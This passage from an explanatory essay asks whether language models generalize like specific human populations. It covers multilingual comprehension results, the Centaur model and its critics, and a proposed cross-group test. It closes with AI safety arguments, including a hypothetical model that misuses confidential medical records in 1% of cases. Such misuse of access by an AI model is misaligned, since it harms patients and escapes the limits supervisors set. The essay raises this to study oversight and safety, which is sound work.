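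The researchers recruited 40 native speakers of each language on Prolific and ran each model 40 times per language. These are the accuracy rates for half of the languages:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
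| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages. GPT-4o scored 1 percentage point below Spanish speakers, 12 below English speakers and 39 below Japanese speakers. Researchers who tested only Spanish would have concluded that it was humanlike, but in Japanese it did little better than guessing between yes and no.

None of the three models did best in English, and the results don't simply favor the languages of WEIRD countries. All three did better in languages closer to Spanish, and having more speakers helped mainly in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models break text into pieces may suit some languages better than others.

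The Prolific participants probably don't represent all speakers of their languages, but this matters less than it would for a moral dilemma, because the question has a right answer that nearly everyone tested could find. The researchers note that they tested a limited set of sentence structures, so a broader test might rank the languages differently.

Their result suggests another reason for caution about the crash dilemmas. A model that understands a language poorly may choose almost at random, or always choose the first option, and either pattern would bring its rates closer to 50%. Its misalignment score could then make it look more humanlike than it does in a language it understands well. This might help explain why models did no worse in less widely spoken languages, though nobody has tested it on the models Jin and colleagues used. A short comprehension test in every language before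 the dilemmas would be an easy way to check.

### Newer models

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the newest models, but these were smaller ones such as Magistral Small and Gemma 4 E2B. Vicario and colleagues used a model from 2024. The older results are a poor guide to current models because updates don't always preserve a model's likeness to people. Successive OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o leaned the same way in their survey answers, but a single update doubled one Llama model's distance from people on the crash dilemmas.

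## What a comparison with one population shows about generalization

The comparisons so far measure how closely a model's answers match a population's on a particular test. To generalize like that population, a model would also have to match it on new kinds of questions.

### Average, spread and extension

A researcher who reports that a model answers like a group may mean that it gives the group's average answer, that it gives each answer as often as the group does, or that it goes from familiar items to new ones as the group does. Only the third is a claim about generalization, and a model can match the group's average or its distribution of answers without generalizing as the group does.

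Suppose a survey asks people to rate how justifiable an action is from 1 to 10. Half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 9, so the average is 5. A model that always answers 5 matches the average, but nobody in the group gave that answer, so the total variation distance between the model's answers and the group's is 1, the maximum.

A model can also match the spread on familiar items but not on novel ones. In the invented example with groups A and B, the model was within one percentage point of both groups on the familiar item but 33 points away from B on the novel one.

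When Atari and colleagues correlated GPT's average answers with each country's, they tested only the first claim, and rather leniently, because the correlation would still be perfect if every answer from the model were one point higher than the country's. Their calculation also doesn't separate familiar questions from novel ones, and most adults have already thought about religion, family and politics. The crash-dilemma studies have a similar limit, because a model could spare the young as often as people do but in different dilemmas.

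### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a model meant to predict people's choices in unfamiliar tasks. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and each choice and its result.

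They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by continuing its training on this narrower material. They kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. The training penalized only errors in predicting people's choices, not the rest of the text.

The penalty is the cross-entropy described earlier, so the model is trained to match the spread of participants' answers as well as their average. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%, while guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

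| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The task's structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the test on new people, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

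The test of the new cover story used the two-step task, a game in which a player's first choice usually leads to a particular place where the player looks for a reward. Players in Psych-101 chose spaceships that flew to planets. Centaur also predicted the choices of people who played a version with magic carpets.

The new structure was Maggie's farm, a game in which players choose among three options. Psych-101 contained games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialized model was a weak baseline here. Its settings came from a two-option game, and it did little better than the 1.10 scored by guessing evenly among three options.

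The logical reasoning result is harder to interpret. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which usually offers five options. Giving each of five options equal probability scores 1.61. If the average covers only five-option questions, Centaur improved on Llama but did no better than guessing.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on six other kinds of experiment that weren't in Psych-101, including the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Centaur clearly beat Llama on five of them.

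To test whether Centaur's behaviour varies as people's does, researchers let it play some games by itself, with its own earlier choices as the record of play. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, while others work out which first choice is likely to lead back to the reward. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds and mixtures of the two. This is better evidence of humanlike variety than a matching average would be, though it comes from a single game.

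### Who the participants were

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has "a strong bias" towards WEIRD populations, though it includes some cross-cultural research, such as a study of temporal discounting in 61 countries. They would like future transcripts to include each participant's age, personality and socioeconomic status, so that a model could learn how individuals differ.

The test on new people doesn't correct for this bias, because the held-out 10% took part in the same experiments as everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the held-out participants are WEIRD and Centaur scores 0.44 on them, while on the other 5% it does no better than a coin toss and scores 0.69. The overall score would be

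0.95 × 0.44 + 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 0.45

This is so close to 0.44 that a total failure on people outside the West could go unnoticed. To detect it, researchers would have to report results by country, or train the model without participants from one country and then test it on people from that country.

The other tests changed the task, and their results provide little evidence about whether Centaur would work equally well in another population. The Moral Machine had players all over the world, but Binz and colleagues report a single average for it. Their results support the claim that a model trained on these participants can predict similar people in some new tasks. Extending that claim to other people requires separate evidence that they generalize in the same way, and the bracket task gives some reason to doubt that they do.

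### Whether Centaur uses the task at all

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts people's choices without using much information about the problem they were solving. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. They found that Centaur beat specialized models even when they removed the task, but that it did worse than such models in other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

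An analysis by Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For two experiments, one on gambles and the 61-country one on discounting, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones. Centaur then lost its advantage over the specialized models and only matched them.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks on which it had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always choose J, or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

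The result with false instructions is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the person in the transcript wasn't always choosing J, so even a good predictor would ignore the instruction to do so. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use some information about the task. The result with only the choices left is harder to dismiss.

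This criticism matters for the choice of population because people in many places probably tend to repeat their recent choices, and a model that relied on this habit might predict all of them about equally well. A researcher could then conclude that the model generalizes like people everywhere, even though it had learned almost nothing about how any of them think about the problem.

### Predicting a choice and producing behaviour

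In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person over a whole session. Their example is a game in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that always expects players to repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. But if it plays the game itself, it will keep choosing the same option after the swap, which most people don't do.

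Centaur showed a version of this problem. It predicted choices in this game well, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap and in some runs never changed its choice. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning program rather than people, so this part of the study compares Centaur with people only indirectly.

The team used human data for another game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same game, 54.1 points compared with 52.8. Both results can be correct, since a player can match people's average earnings without choosing the way they do.

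Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. Participants have to discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialized model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

### Whether good predictions reveal how people think

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur hasn't faced severe tests, that it behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) cites critics' examples of Centaur recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman speed. No human population does these things, so choosing a different reference population wouldn't make this behaviour humanlike.

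Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that nobody had tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur was given. Some of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure. Some of the remaining difference between Centaur and people could therefore come from the format, and a fair test would give both the same text.

Different mechanisms can also produce equally good predictions. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without any training on the task. This is a problem for claims about generalization, because two models that agree on existing experiments may predict different results in new ones.

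In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built CORE, a much smaller model than Centaur, from established psychological principles such as learning from prediction errors and forgetting. CORE predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Its training data included other sessions of the same experiments, so this result doesn't show that CORE would do better on new experiments.

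When used in place of the participants, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12. One of the effects it missed was a change in people's moral judgements when a dilemma is worded differently. Binz and Schulz suggest that these tasks depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, which CORE never had. Populations also differ in this kind of knowledge, as the Itza' and the American students did in what they knew about animals. Laboratory choices alone may therefore be a poor basis for predicting how a particular population will extend what it knows.

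### Replies and later evidence

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators didn't respond to its questions about Liu and Ding's criticism before the article was published. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study. He thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but haven't refuted the wider research programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text.

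Centaur's creators later gave a partial answer to the charge that it had merely learned its training tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants and more cross-cultural studies. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur matched people's choices better than a model without that training, with an average effect size of 0.28, which psychologists usually call small. This makes pure memorization of the training tasks unlikely. But the transcripts still contained each person's earlier choices, so the result doesn't rule out the shortcut that Xie and Zhu describe.

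### Novelty depends on who is answering

An item can be new to one population, familiar to another and present in a model's training text. Someone in a city with driverless taxis may have argued with friends about whom the cars should protect. A farmer who has never heard of such a car has to think about the car as well as the dilemma. A language model's training text probably includes newspaper articles about the Moral Machine, including what most players chose.

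This gives four possible cases:

| | The item or its results are in the model's training text | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the people tested** | Both may be recalling an answer | People may recall; the model has to generalize |
| **New to the people tested** | People have to generalize; the model may recall | Both have to generalize |

Only the bottom right case compares how people generalize with how the model does, and Centaur's tests may not belong there. The experiments with magic carpets, Maggie's farm and law school questions appeared in journals between 2020 and 2022, before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Binz and colleagues checked whether Llama had memorized the Psych-101 transcripts and found no sign of it. But Llama could have learned what participants usually do from articles describing the experiments, without having seen the transcripts.

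Differences in familiarity with the test items also complicate comparisons between populations, and between experienced crowdworkers and other people from the same area. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing items after the model's training has ended, asking participants whether they have seen anything similar, and separately analysing the results of those who have.

### A test of the stronger claim

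To show that a model generalizes as a particular group does, researchers could test whether the group's answers to familiar problems allow the model to predict its answers to new ones. The test would work like this:

1. Recruit people from several populations and have everyone answer the same familiar and novel items.
2. Give the model one group's familiar answers, without naming the group, so that the model can't rely on what it has read about a country.
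3. Have the model predict how often that group will give each answer to the novel items.
4. Repeat this with each of the other groups' familiar answers.

The error for group g, when the model has received the familiar answers of group h, is

error(h → g) = average distance between the model's predictions from h's familiar answers and g's actual novel answers

If the model has learned how each group generalizes, error(g → g) should be clearly smaller than error(h → g) for every pair of different groups g and h. The error(g → g) should also be close to the distance between two random halves of group g, because disagreement and chance within the group limit how accurate any prediction can look.

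On the novel item, 70% of invented group A and 35% of invented group B choose X, so comparing a model with only one of these groups isn't enough to show that it generalizes like humans.

| Invented data | Predicted share choosing X | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, given A's familiar answers | 66% | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Model 1, given B's familiar answers | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
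| Model 2, given A's familiar answers | 66% | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Model 2, given B's familiar answers | 40% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A researcher who tested only group A would find both models equally good, with an error of 0.04. If each group had 400 members, two random halves of a group would typically differ by 4 or 5 percentage points, so neither model could be expected to do much better. But Model 1 predicts roughly A's answer whichever group's answers it receives, while Model 2 uses the familiar answers to tell the groups apart and predicts both groups' answers nearly correctly. A real study would need many items, because the result on one could be luck.

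The familiar items must also contain some information about how the groups differ. In the original example, 80% of A and 78% of B chose X on the only familiar item. No method could predict a 35-point gap from that. Failing such a test would show only that the researchers had given the model too little information, not that it generalizes badly.

Passing would not prove that the model reasons as the group does, because a different process might give the same predictions. But it would be direct evidence that the model matches the group on novel items, which a match on familiar items can't provide.

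### Studies that come close

No published study seems to combine all these steps, though some include parts of them. Dao-Sy and colleagues came close to comparing error(g → g) with error(h → g). They gave models personas from the wrong country, and these worked almost as well as personas from the right one. However, the dilemmas probably weren't new to the models, and a persona is a summary rather than a full set of answers.

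Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models available details about individual participants, such as age, gender, nationality and education. This barely changed how well the models predicted each person's choices, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a model generalize like a population by naming the population. But a person's nationality contains much less information than their answers to fifty related questions, so the proposed test could still succeed.

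Psych-201 records many participants' nationalities, so researchers could run part of the test with existing data. They could fine-tune a model on every country except one, then compare its errors on participants from that country with its errors on held-out participants from the other countries. They would still need new data to separate familiar items from novel ones in each population.

### Safety arguments based on imitating people

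Some proposals for safe AI depend on a system acting in new situations roughly as a person would. In 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed one called cognitive emulation. The idea was to build systems that reason in humanlike steps, so that their abilities stay within limits people understand and their mistakes resemble human ones. The hope is that much of people's long experience of supervising other people would carry over to such systems.

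The proposal refers to humans in general rather than a particular population, which is enough for some purposes. For example, almost any group of people would serve as the reference if the aim is to avoid a system that recalls thousands of digits or pursues a plan no person could follow.

A comparison with one population isn't enough when different populations would act differently. In the ten-society study, people in Los Angeles judged a deliberate poisoning much more harshly than an accidental one, while the Himba made little or no distinction. A system that copied one group's reasoning would surprise supervisors from the other. Imitation is supposed to be useful largely because it lets supervisors predict what the system will do.

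Cognitive emulation aims to copy how people think and not just what they choose, so Centaur's failures don't refute it. But they show that it would be hard to verify, since quite different models predict people's choices about equally well, and predicting those choices therefore wouldn't establish that a system reasons like a person.

Ordinary commercial development may also be making models less like people. The 2026 study found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, made models worse at predicting human choices. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the average effect grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The text predictors improved with each generation, so a safety argument based on their likeness to people may not apply to the assistants that companies release.

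A more basic difficulty is that some situations have no human baseline. Nobody has had to decide what to do while running as a thousand copies, or while able to read every message in a company. Researchers can ask people what they would do in such situations, but the answers are guesses.

A model could match a human population exactly and still behave unacceptably. Suppose 1% of the people in a population would misuse confidential medical records if they had access to them. A model that reproduced the population's distribution of behaviour would misuse the records in 1% of cases, or 10,000 times in a million requests. Hospitals manage this risk among their staff by limiting what each person can see and dismissing those who abuse their access. They couldn't dismiss only the part of a model that misuses records, so its developers would have to decide which human conduct it should not copy.
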